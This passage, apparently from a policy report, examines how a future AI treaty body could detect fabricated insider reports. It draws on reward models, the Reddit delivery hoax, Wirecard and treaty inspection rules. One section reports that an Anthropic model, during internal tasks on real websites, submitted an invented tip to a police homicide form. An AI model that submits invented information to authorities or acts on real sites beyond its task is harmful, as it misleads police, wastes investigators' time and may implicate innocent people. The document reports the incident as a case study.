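| Accurate | 100 | 50 | 88 | 1,400 |
| Inaccurate | 100 | 50 | 150 | 400 |
| Accurate | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 90 |

The last row is the most worrying for a treaty. Buccirossi and colleagues argue that large rewards need criminal penalties, because an informant may have little money to lose in fines. But an informant who has received asylum is probably out of reach of the courts in the country she accused. The country that took her in would have to prosecute her itself, and admit that it had given asylum to someone who lied. With a penalty of only 10, any reward above 90 makes lying worthwhile, even though the court is as accurate as before.

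According to the formulas in the paper by Buccirossi and colleagues, better protection from retaliation makes both true and false reports more attractive, though the paper's summary of policy effects gives the opposite effect. A stricter standard of proof discourages both kinds. If the reward is larger than the cost of retaliation, a more accurate court is the one change that always helps. The paper concludes that reward schemes are likely to disappoint in countries with weak courts.

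The accuracy of reports under an AI treaty would depend on the kind of accusation. A large reward might be fairly safe for information about hidden chips, because inspectors can count them, but it could attract lies about what a declared data centre had computed.

False reports also weaken the incentive to obey. In the model, when employees report only real violations, a company facing a fine of 100 in the accurate court breaks the law only if it gains more than 80. If employees accuse every company, an innocent one has a 10% chance of being fined, so a gain of more than 70 is enough to make breaking the law worthwhile. A signatory that expected constant accusations might similarly have less reason to comply.

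### What the reward models leave out

Yehonatan Givati (2016) built an earlier model, which Buccirossi and colleagues summarise, of how large a reward should be when whistleblowers suffer personal losses and a reward may encourage false reports. As those losses grow, the best reward rises over one range and falls over another, and the same is true as the risk of false reports grows. A plausible reason is that an agency first has to pay more to persuade honest people to speak, until the sum needed would attract so many liars that a smaller reward is better. Givati also found that paying whistleblowers is better than ordinary policing when the risk of a false report is low enough. His model doesn't include a court that can detect a false report and punish whoever made it, which is the main thing Buccirossi and colleagues added.

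Neither model deals much with people who are wrong but sincere. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi and colleagues quote, thinks that outright inventions are unlikely under the SEC's programme because of the perjury rule and the requirement that the agency bring a case before it pays. She worries instead that a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. For example, an electrician who knows that a report of hidden chips could earn him a million dollars may become suspicious of an ordinary server room.

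Rewards seem to bring out true information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in industries such as health care, where whistleblowers could claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% in industries where they could not. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many innocent companies faced accusations. The industries may also have differed in other ways.

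An informant can also take money to stay silent. Buccirossi and colleagues show that a guilty company may bribe an employee who raises a problem internally, because the bribe can cost less than the expected fine. With a fine of 100 and the accurate court, the guilty company would pay up to 80. An innocent company would pay up to 10 to avoid a false complaint, if it believed the employee would file one. Under an AI treaty an innocent company might pay much more, because a search can interrupt a training run whatever the inspectors conclude. A blackmailer could demand money from the owner of a lawful data centre for not sending an anonymous letter, and the treaty body would never hear of the payment.

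### Rewards for tips about smuggled chips

The closest American proposal to a scheme to pay informants for AI compliance is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. It proposed to give people who report breaches of the chip export rules a share of the resulting fines. The bill covered American law and would not have paid for evidence that a government was breaking a treaty.

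If informants are paid from the fines, an invented shipment would rarely earn them anything, because officials must build a case before they can impose a fine. But a tip that leads to a large fine on a famous company pays far more than one about an unknown reseller, so an informant could be tempted to put the famous company's name in place of the real buyer's on an otherwise accurate delivery record.

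The people most likely to have such records are freight agents, warehouse staff and brokers, many of them outside the United States. American prosecutors could find it hard to punish them for lying, so the penalty in the model might be close to zero for the informants with the best access. A broker might also sell a genuine record to American officials as proof of smuggling, then offer it to a treaty body as proof of a secret training cluster, and later to a newspaper. The delivery could be real, but the claim about what the chips were doing would be a guess that became more dramatic with each sale.

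Paid false reports would therefore probably depend more on what buyers want than on the treaty's calendar. A public scandal could create demand, as an advertised reward does, and the same story may reappear with a different company's name. Sharp had one employer to accuse and a personal deadline, whereas an informant who sells information for a living can wait, and can change the story if the first buyer turns it down.

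## How investigators test an insider claim, and what motive can tell them

A letter about a hidden cluster might come from an honest engineer, a foreign intelligence service or a broker who has already sold the story twice. Investigators usually have to test the claim before they know which. They can check whether the source had the job and access they describe, where the documents came from, whether the claim fits physical or computing records, and whether anyone confirms it independently. In January 2026 a journalist used most of these checks to expose a false insider in a case about food delivery, not AI.

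### The food-delivery hoax

An anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of cheating its customers and drivers. The user alleged that the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look fast, and gave each driver a "desperation score" so it could offer the neediest less money. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

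Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user, who replied within nine minutes. The user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats badge as proof of employment, and the next morning sent an 18-page technical document marked "Confidential" on every page. Newton admits that the document fooled him at first. He grew suspicious when the user could not suggest any current or former colleague who might explain it.

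Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools embed in the images they produce. Gemini reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye, then deleted the account a few hours later.

The denials were much less useful than these checks. *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Tony Xu, wrote on 3 January that the post did not describe his company. But a guilty company would have denied it too, and because the post named no company, no single company could refute it. Pringle's article still described the post's legitimacy as "up for debate", although it appeared after Platformer had called the post a hoax.

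### Identity and access

Investigators need to establish that the source exists, held the job, and could have seen the reported events from that job. Bill Burkett, who gave CBS the Bush memos, was a real retired officer, but he had no first-hand knowledge of the events in the memos.

This check works best against invented people, such as Storm-1516's actors or an engineer made up by a company's consultants. An invented engineer has no tax records or former colleagues. The check is the obvious first step with a video from an unknown whistleblower, because it takes little technical skill and can end the inquiry in a day.

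The accused employer holds the best records, but asking for them would warn it. Investigators can instead ask the source for a payslip or pension statement, or talk to people who have left the company. They would have to promise to keep the source's name from everyone else, and they might be unable to do so under the draft treaty, because the treaty body passes whatever it receives to both governments.

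A refusal to give a name is therefore weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. Newton's source fled when he asked for one, but a frightened engineer might do the same. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of impostors and 40% of real insiders would break off contact at that point, a refusal would cut the odds that the source is genuine by a little more than half. That is a reason to spend less time on the source, but not to discard a claim that investigators can check in another way.

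The check is almost useless against a real employee who lies. Nickolas Sharp, the developer who stole Ubiquiti's data and then posed as a whistleblower, would have passed it easily. To catch someone like him, investigators also have to ask whether the source had the access to cause the reported event.

### The provenance of documents

Newton writes that for most of his career an 18-page technical paper would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Length was evidence because a real insider could copy a long document in a minute, while an impostor had to write it. AI tools have removed most of that difference. Newton estimates that someone could now generate the report within minutes and the badge within seconds.

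In an invented example, 30% of genuine insiders can supply a long internal document. If only 1% of impostors used to make one, receiving it multiplied the odds that the source was genuine by 30. If 20% of impostors now send one, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5, even if the document is as long and well presented as before.

Cheaper forgery matters most for people with little to gain. In the payoff model, the hostile state expects +41 from a two-week decision when a fake costs 5 to make and about +46 when it costs 0.5, so its behaviour hardly changes. The anonymous individual's result rises from +1 to about +6, and the lie stays worthwhile for a wait of up to about four and a half weeks, compared with two and a half before. Cheap documents would therefore bring in more false reports from pranksters and people with minor grudges, and the treaty body's staff would have to read them all.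 Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, assumed that the delivery post was a prank, but told Platformer that such material takes up time reporters would otherwise spend on real leads. He compared it to a tactic of Russian influence operations.

Software that guesses whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a poor replacement for length. The Verge, a technology news site, ran the Reddit post through several detectors. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated it as probably written by AI, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as written by a human. An investigator who used only one of them would not have known that the others disagreed. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a claim is true, because an honest engineer might use a chatbot to translate her letter or to hide a writing style that her manager would recognise.

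The watermark was better evidence because Google's software adds it deliberately, so the check doesn't depend on style. But Gemini's result could mean that Google AI had either generated the image or only edited it. The user had offered a badge with the name blurred, and using an AI tool to blur a genuine badge might have produced a similar result. The watermark was therefore a strong reason to ask for more proof, and a fake became much more likely once the user fled. A negative result would have meant little, since many image generators don't use Google's watermark.

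The document's content held better clues than its appearance. The post made several unrelated accusations, and the document, supposedly about the design of one AI system, supported all of them. It also had a section on evading regulators. A former ridesharing engineer told Newton that companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused papers and don't write down sinister plans. Real leaked files tend to be partial and dull, and they usually contain material unrelated to the accusation. A document that confirms every point of a complaint therefore deserves closer checking.

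Provenance checks are most useful against a foreign state that forges papers and a campaign group that publishes files it received from someone else. They can also catch a former employee who passes off old records as new, if investigators can compare the dates with the person's last day at work. Investigators have to examine each file separately, because genuine files can make false ones in the same leak more believable. Russian military intelligence leaked such a mix of campaign emails shortly before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election.

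A false claim can also come with a genuine document, such as an authentic photograph of a lawful server hall. Investigators who have traced a document's origin still have to compare its contents with the building.

### Physical and computing records

Investigators can test a specific claim by looking for its consequences. For example, they can check a report of a thousand undeclared H100 chips in a warehouse against the site's power use. An eight-chip server of that generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 125 servers would need about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the grid operator's hourly readings show that the site has never drawn more than 0.2 megawatts, the claim is almost certainly false, whoever made it.

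Readings that do show 1.3 megawatts prove much less, because a cold store or a small factory can use that much, so these records are better for refuting a claim than for confirming it. They also have to be detailed enough to reveal a short run. At the draft treaty's figures, a thousand chips could finish a forbidden run in twelve days, and a monthly bill would show only an average of about half a megawatt.

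This is the strongest check on exile groups that name a site. Outside researchers, for example, used satellite images and a contractor's GPS tracks to undermine the claim about Lavizan-3 without entering Iran. It should also work well on rival companies. A company's complaint is likely to consist of true facts about chip orders and power contracts, so tracing its documents would find nothing wrong. Investigators would have to count the chips or examine their workload to learn whether the suspicion was justified.

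A former employee's lie is harder to test this way because it may be about who ordered a run at a declared data centre, which power readings and chip counts can't show. Investigators would need logs that show which account started the job, when, and on whose instructions. An insider with administrator access can alter logs, as Sharp did, so investigators would want a copy that neither the insider nor the company could change.

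The accused party's records need the same scrutiny as the accuser's documents. A government that had hidden a cluster could produce false electricity bills from a state-owned utility. Data from sensors that the treaty body installed itself, or a foreign chip supplier's delivery records, would be stronger evidence.

### Independence of sources

If two people describe the same warehouse, investigators have to find out whether both saw it themselves. Newton's source said he had already shared the document with other reporters. If three of them had written about it, readers might have counted that one document as three confirmations.

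Investigators can easily ask an insider for a second witness, and a convincing one is hard to fake. In the hoax, that question first made Newton doubt the story. A real engineer has worked with other people, some of whom have left the company and have no reason to protect it. But violators might limit a secret training run to a handful of loyal people, so an honest engineer might have nobody to suggest.

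Investigators can test whether sources are independent by asking each one how they learned each fact, then looking for details that the sources could only have taken from one another. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong street number, is especially strong evidence of copying, because two witnesses who had seen the building would be unlikely to make it separately. Comparing accounts this way is the best defence against paper mills and other paid informants. It also helps when a campaign group and a newspaper publish the same accusation within days of each other.

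The check puts honest informants at risk, because someone has to know who the sources are to compare them. A cheating government would have a strong reason to steal a registry of every insider who has reported a violation.

### How far a single check can move the probability

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites that could hold a hidden cluster, and 5% of them do. Insiders report 30% of the sites that have one. With no active fabricators, 2% of the sites without one are also reported, through error or malice. The 500 sites with a cluster would then produce 150 reports, and the other 9,500 would produce 190. A report would therefore have a 44% chance (150/340) of being true.

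If fabricators raise the rate for innocent sites from 2% to 10% and honest insiders report as before, there will be 150 true reports and 950 false ones. Each report is then only 14% likely to be true.

Investigators then apply one independent check with a likelihood ratio of 8. For example, hourly power readings might fit the claim at 80% of reported sites that are guilty and at 10% of those that are innocent. That leaves 120 true reports and 95 false ones, so a report that passes is 56% likely to be true.

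| False reports | Before any check | After passing the check | After failing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of innocent sites | 44% | 86% | 15% |
| 10% of innocent sites | 14% | 56% | 3% |

The draft treaty lets a country refuse challenge inspections beyond the first 20 each year. Those 20 would find about three violations if inspectors chose at random from the 1,100 unchecked reports, and about eleven if they chose from the 215 that passed the check.

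The check also rejects 30 of the 150 true reports, so if investigators discarded every failure, a fifth of the honest insiders would get no response. If a report also passed a second, independent check with the same ratio, the probability that it was true would rise to 91%. If the second check relied on the same power readings, the probability would stay at 56%, even if the check carried an official signature.

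These estimates all depend on the 5% starting figure, and nobody knows the true figure for a treaty that doesn't exist. If it were 1%, a report that passed one check would still be only 20% likely to be true when fabricators are active. Investigators would do better to state the range of starting figures they consider reasonable than to defend one number. They could then see whether the decision changes within that range.

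### What motive can tell an investigator

Motive helps investigators choose a check. In the example with active fabricators, innocent sites attract reports 10% of the time. Suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from invented insiders and 2 from real employees who are lying or mistaken, and that an identity check passes 90% of real employees and 10% of invented ones. A report whose author passes would then be 35% likely to be true, up from 14%. If 8 points came from real employees and 2 from invented insiders, the same check would raise the probability only to 16%, and staff should start with the logs.

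So if a treaty body has good reason to suspect a foreign operation, it should verify the people and documents first. If the claim comes from a company in the middle of mass redundancies, the body should start with the computing records. The suspicion affects only the order of the checks, and the body should still judge the claim by their results.

The table summarizes the patterns for the six actors. "Documented" means that at least one real case fits the cell, though none of the cases involved an AI treaty, and some of the false claims may have been sincere. "Inferred" means that the cell is based on the actor's interests or on the payoff model.

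| Actor | Form | Timing | Strongest check | Likely time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State outside the agreement | Documented: staged insider or forged material, released through others | Inferred: just before a summit or ratification | Documented: identity for a video; provenance for papers | Documented: hours or days for the fake, months or longer for its author |
| Exile or opposition group | Documented: a doubtful claim attached to a real place or person | Documented: weeks before a deadline or ratification | Documented: physical records, if it names a site | Documented: days to weeks for a named site, decades for a forged letter |
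| Rival AI company | Inferred: selected true facts, sent through a lawyer or consultant | Inferred: just before a competitor's launch or approval | Inferred: chip, power and workload records | Inferred: days once inspectors arrive, years for a hidden sponsor |
| Campaign group | Documented: public accusation that mixes real papers with an inflated or doubtful claim | Inferred: around a vote, summit or launch | Documented: provenance, by comparison with the original papers | Documented: days to a few months |
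| Former employee with a grievance | Documented: accurate detail around one false accusation | Documented: within days of a search of the person's home | Documented: access logs and other computing records | Documented: months before the public learns of it |
| Paid informant | Documented: a series of reports, some of them true | Inferred: after an advertised reward or a scandal | Documented: independence of sources | Documented: years, if payment comes before confirmation |

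Most of the documented cells in the table rest on one or two cases, and none include failed fabrications. The table also can't include fakes that nobody has exposed yet, so its times to exposure are probably too short.

### A false tip that nobody meant to send

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*). One of the pages was the police department's form for tips on unsolved murders. The tip read in part, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

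Anthropic had told the model not to open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of behaviour. Anthropic wrote that the cases it found in these categories "had minimal real-world impact". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports the company's view, based on the transcript, that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic added that further analysis might change this view.

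The Philadelphia police department objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The department published its statement before Anthropic's report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes this as the first known case in which a rogue AI appears to have tried to send a bogus tip to the authorities.

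No person wrote the tip, believed it or knew that the police had it, so it was neither a fabricated report nor a mistaken one in the usual sense. An investigator who began by asking who stood to gain would have found no grievance, buyer or deadline.

Someone comparing the tip with the web page could have quickly caught the mismatch. The tip mentioned a person "matching the description", but the page described no suspect. The name and contact fields were blank, which the form allowed, so the police had nobody to question. The only record that could explain the tip was Anthropic's transcript, which the company didn't find until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October.

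In practice, a spam filter stopped the tip. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that the site's email system flagged the message, and that the police found it in the spam folder after meeting Anthropic's representatives on 8 October. Officials didn't explain why the filter had caught it. The filter is only partly reassuring, because a spam folder that nobody checks for 11 weeks might also contain messages from real witnesses. The department's stated rule, that a tip is "a lead to assess — not an established fact", protects the accused only if somebody assesses the tip.

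A treaty body's reporting form would be just as open to automated visitors. In the example without active fabricators, 2% of innocent sites attract a report. If stray software raised that to 5%, the chance that a report was true would fall from 44% to 24%, even though no state or company had set out to weaken the treaty.

### Wirecard and the short-sellers' plot

Wirecard was a German payments company that entered the country's leading share index in 2018. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported evidence of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. The newspaper had internal documents from Pav Gill, a lawyer who had headed the company's legal team in the region. Wirecard denied the claims and accused short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, of colluding with journalists.

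The theory was plausible, since short-sellers had been attacking Wirecard for years and made money from bad news. The German financial regulator, BaFin, took it seriously. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. BaFin had also asked an accounting watchdog to review the company's books, but the review hadn't finished when the company collapsed.

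In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve its accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed. Two banks in the Philippines that were supposed to hold the money said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the papers showing otherwise were false. The company filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal, nearly 17 months after the first article based on Gill's documents. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists.

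The four checks would have been a better guide than asking who was profiting. Gill had held the job he described, and his documents came from Wirecard's own internal inquiry. The forged papers in the case were the company's. Reporters visited the registered address of one of Wirecard's supposed business partners in the Philippines and found a family home. The decisive check was to ask the banks, which anyone with the authority could have done in 2019.

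The short-sellers had a motive, but it would have led them to attack a fraudulent company as readily as an honest one, and probably more so. A trader who bets against a company loses money if its shares recover, so a true accusation is less risky than a false one. Suppose short-sellers attack 30% of fraudulent companies and 3% of honest ones. Their attack then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of fraud, even though they all act for money. A rival AI company that would benefit from a competitor's inspection may be in a similar position if it expects penalties for a false complaint. If the accuser faces no penalty for being wrong, the ratio falls towards 1 and the report is weak evidence of a violation, but it is not evidence of innocence.

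An accused government would have more power than Wirecard had to make this argument. It could name a real foreign opponent of the treaty, show that the opponent welcomed the report, and demand an inquiry into the informant. Even if all of that were accurate, the chips could still be in the warehouse.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Discussion of an insider can quickly shift from the claim to the campaign around it, as it did in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked for only months after several years at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His thread drew more than 170 million views, and some people called the resignation a setup.

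One suspicion was that Coxon would profit if the alarm raised Anthropic's value. Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon said he would not, because he hadn't stayed long enough for his shares to vest. Another suspicion was that someone had organised the campaign. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon answered, "Not at all."

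The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty used in the examples here. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

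If the report is right, his answer to Baier is hard to defend. But the email concerns an interview the day after he resigned, so it doesn't show that the firm planned the resignation or wrote the thread. He also gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, which suggests he prepared, as you would expect of anyone who wanted to be heard.

Pirate Wires did not dispute the warning. The warning's claim about what AI developers believe was easy to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His statement confirms that some developers hold this view, but it does not show that they are right. Checking Coxon's employment or finances could not show whether the forecast is correct either. Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets.

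His warning wasn't a violation report either, since there was no treaty to break. Had he reported a secret training run, the communications firm would have mattered only if a second insider had come forward with the same story. Investigators would then have needed to know whether the firm had introduced both of them.

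## Rules that make fabrication less rewarding

Investigators can test a report only after someone sends it, but the governments that write a treaty can discourage fabrication beforehand by reducing what a fabricator expects to gain. In the payoff model, this expected gain is G × S − C − k × L: the gain from a reaction, times the chance that the report is still unrefuted when the decision comes, minus the money and effort spent making it and the expected loss from being traced by investigators. Honest informants use the same channels as liars, so most rules that lower the expected gain also make a true report riskier to send or slower to act on.

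### Stopping an abusive inspection

The draft AI treaty borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has rules against false alarms. Under Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand an inspection of any place in another member state, but must refrain from "unfounded" requests. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. Stopping an inspection requires three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

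Twelve hours leaves little time for checking. At the 25% weekly refutation rate used earlier, a fake would go unrefuted for that long 98% of the time. The vote can stop an obviously absurd request, but it barely lowers S for a careful forgery.

After the inspectors report, the Council also reviews whether the requesting state abused its right, and if so it must examine whether that state should pay any of the cost. This possible penalty raises L for the requesting state, but not for a foreign service that gave it planted evidence. The rule mainly gives governments a reason to check a document before acting on it. It can also hurt an honest insider with thin evidence, because a cautious government may decline to take up her report.

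The Convention also limits what an accuser can gain from the visit. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job, and the accused state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access. Similar rules in an AI treaty would lower G for a rival company that hoped to halt a training run or learn how a competitor arranges its chips. They would also make it easier for a real violator to hide evidence, so some honest reports would lead to inconclusive inspections.

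Nobody knows how well these safeguards work. By July 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, no member state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention. The rules may have discouraged abuse, or the procedure may seem so hostile that even states with good evidence avoid it. Members have instead requested other kinds of mission, in countries such as Syria, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

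Only member states can start an investigation. The organisation's own staff cannot, as the OPCW (2025) told its Executive Council that October. An exile group, company or campaigner therefore has to persuade a government to adopt its claim, which raises C. An honest insider has to do the same, and if her own government is the one cheating, she needs a foreign one. The alternative, a national investigation, can be worse because it leaves the accused country to gather the evidence. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, the United Kingdom again asked Sudan to complete such an investigation into alleged chemical attacks there.

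### Penalties for lying and delayed rewards

The European Union's Directive 2019/1937 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Article 23 requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for anyone who knowingly reports or publishes false information, and to provide for compensation for any damage this causes. It also requires penalties for people who obstruct reports, retaliate against whistleblowers, bring vexatious lawsuits against them or reveal their identity.

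A penalty raises L, and it works best on people a court can reach, such as former employees and paid informants. In the payoff model, an anonymous individual with a 10% chance of being traced has an expected payoff of +1 from a false report when the penalty is 50 and the decision takes two weeks. Raising the penalty to 150 lowers the expected payoff to −9.

One objection to heavier penalties is that they deter honest people more than foreign agents. Suppose an engineer values exposing a real violation at 10, and fears a 10% chance that a court will wrongly conclude that she lied. With a penalty of 50, she still gains 5 by reporting. With a penalty of 150, she loses 5, so she stays silent. The hostile state's result is +41 under either penalty, because its officers never enter a country that would arrest them. The heavier penalty would then prevent a true report and a minor liar's false one,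 without deterring the most dangerous fabricator.

A narrower rule would solve much of this problem. The directive penalises people only if they are shown to have known their information was false, so honest mistakes aren't punishable. If that standard cut the engineer's fear of a wrongful penalty from 10% to 2%, she would gain 7 by reporting even with the penalty at 150. A stricter standard of proof also helps liars, but if it halved the anonymous liar's risk to 5%, he would still expect to lose about 1.

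Penalties can also affect a foreign service indirectly. If the treaty body checks identities, the service needs a real employee to sign the report, and that employee will want more money when the penalty is higher, which raises the service's C. The effect disappears if the reporting line accepts anonymous messages, because the service can then invent an engineer and nobody risks prison for signing.

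Who imposes the penalty matters just as much. A government that was cheating could prosecute an honest engineer for making a false report, and its courts might convict her. An AI treaty would need to leave the decision to the country where the informant has taken refuge, or to a panel that the accused does not control, and to bar any penalty until inspectors have visited the site. An inspection that finds nothing would not be enough by itself to justify a penalty, because the chips may have been moved.

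The directive also has a better test of who deserves protection than the draft treaty's "good faith" condition. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and her motives are irrelevant. This test would protect the vengeful but truthful manager in the earlier warehouse example, whose protection is in doubt under the draft treaty.

Paying rewards only after corroboration removes most of what a paid informant could gain from fabrication, as the reward models show. Honest informants would also have to wait, and a clerk who has lost her job may be unable to wait for years. A treaty body could pay her legal and living costs from the start and hold back the reward until her report is corroborated. Asylum should not depend on the report proving true, because a country could then send an honest but mistaken electrician back to face prison. It would be safer to withdraw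 asylum only on proof that the informant knowingly lied.

### Time to answer before an accusation becomes public

A false report does the most damage when people react before anyone has checked it. The EU directive discourages early publication. It generally protects people who go public only if they have already reported to the authorities and the authorities have failed to act within three months, or six in justified cases. There are exceptions, for example when the public is in imminent danger or when reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation.

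This lowers S for anyone who needs the protection. If 25% of the remaining fakes were refuted each week, only about 2% would survive three months of confidential checking. But a thousand hidden chips could complete seven forbidden training runs in that time, so an AI treaty would need to limit the checking period to days or weeks. The rule would not constrain a foreign service or an exile group abroad, since neither needs the protection. It would affect them mainly through the employees and journalists they use. Baker and colleagues go further and describe whistleblower programmes that cover only non-public disclosures, which would leave an honest engineer with no protected alternative if the treaty body ignored her.

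Governments can also question each other privately before making public accusations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should try this first whenever possible, though they keep the right to demand an inspection at once. The accused state has ten days to answer. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or the matter is urgent, the accuser can request a special session of all members. Unlike challenge inspections, this route is in use. France took part in a joint request for clarification on 5 March 2026 and was still pursuing it 60 days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

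A longer consultation makes fabrication much less rewarding for a hostile state. Its expected result is about +51 if the other power decides after ten days, and about −7 if it decides after 60. The five days that the draft AI treaty allows would hardly discourage it. Consultation also has a drawback for honest informants, because the accused government learns which site is under suspicion and may move the chips or start looking for the source. The accuser could reduce that risk by asking about ten sites at once, only one of which an informant had named.

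The parties could respond both quickly and cautiously by separating the decision to inspect from the decision to punish. Inspectors could visit within a day or two, while sanctions and withdrawal waited for their findings. This would make fabrication less useful to a state that wants to turn the two powers against each other. A company could still use a false report to get a rival inspected, so the treaty would also need to limit how intrusive inspections could be.

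### Hiding the informant among routine inspections

Acting on every report can silence the people with the best information. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why. In its model, an authority relies on a witness to report whether someone is breaking the rules, but cannot verify the witness's messages. The suspect cannot see the messages but can see whether the authority intervenes, and can threaten to punish the witness if it does.

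If the authority intervenes only after a report, any intervention proves that the witness spoke. A suspect who threatens the witness never has to carry out the threat if it works, because the witness stays silent and no intervention follows. The authority then receives no complaints, just as it would if the suspect were behaving well.

The solution is for the authority to intervene sometimes without a report, and not always after one. The suspect then can't tell whether the witness spoke, so to keep his threat of retaliation credible he has to punish people who stayed silent, which is a burden on him.

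Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain engineer has reported it, and that inspectors visit 60% of the sites that insiders report. If they never visit other sites, a visit proves that she reported. If they also visit 20% of the sites that nobody has reported, a visit raises the company's estimate only to 25%.

A field experiment supports part of this reasoning. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a share of "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" did not prove that the worker had complained. Reports of physical harassment were nearly four times as common as under direct questioning. The result may not carry over to an engineer who reports a government, who would face a security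 service rather than a manager.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel studied intimidated witnesses, but much of their result also applies to planted reports. An accused government can frighten its own engineers but not a foreign service that invents a report, so threats suppress true reports but not fabricated ones. In the earlier example with active fabricators, a report's chance of being true would fall from 14% to 7% if intimidation silenced half of the honest insiders.

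Inspecting unreported sites also lowers the fabricator's gain. A rival company gains from a false report only to the extent that the report makes a visit more likely. If inspectors visit 60% of reported sites and no unreported ones, a report raises the chance of a visit by 60 percentage points. If they also visit 20% of unreported sites, a report raises it by only 40 points, so the company's gain falls by a third.

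The comparison fails in two ways. A spoiler that wants an angry reaction from the other power doesn't care how the treaty body chooses its inspections. And the authority in the model can intervene whenever it likes, whereas an accused power under the draft treaty could refuse its consent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that an authority can learn about misconduct from how the number of complaints changes with its policy. Planted reports undermine this inference, because a rise in complaints could mean that engineers feel safer or that a foreign service is sending more of them.

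Routine inspections leave fewer visits for following up reports. In the earlier example, inspectors would find about eleven violations if they spent all 20 of a country's yearly challenge inspections on reports that had passed one check. If they instead chose ten of the sites by lot, they would find about six, and a visited company could be only about 52% sure that anyone had reported it. This would help protect informants, but inspectors would miss about five more violations a year in each country, unless more insiders came forward because they felt safer.

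More inspections also mean more opportunities for spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that repeated monitoring could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state can assemble computing power. Governments that fear this restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and the treaty's opponents can use that doubt to demand still more access. A spoiler would benefit from the same doubt, because a vague accusation is hardest to dismiss where inspectors see least. Daley recommends systems that let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept, but says it is conjecture whether they could work against a determined state.

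### How the IAEA weighs information from others

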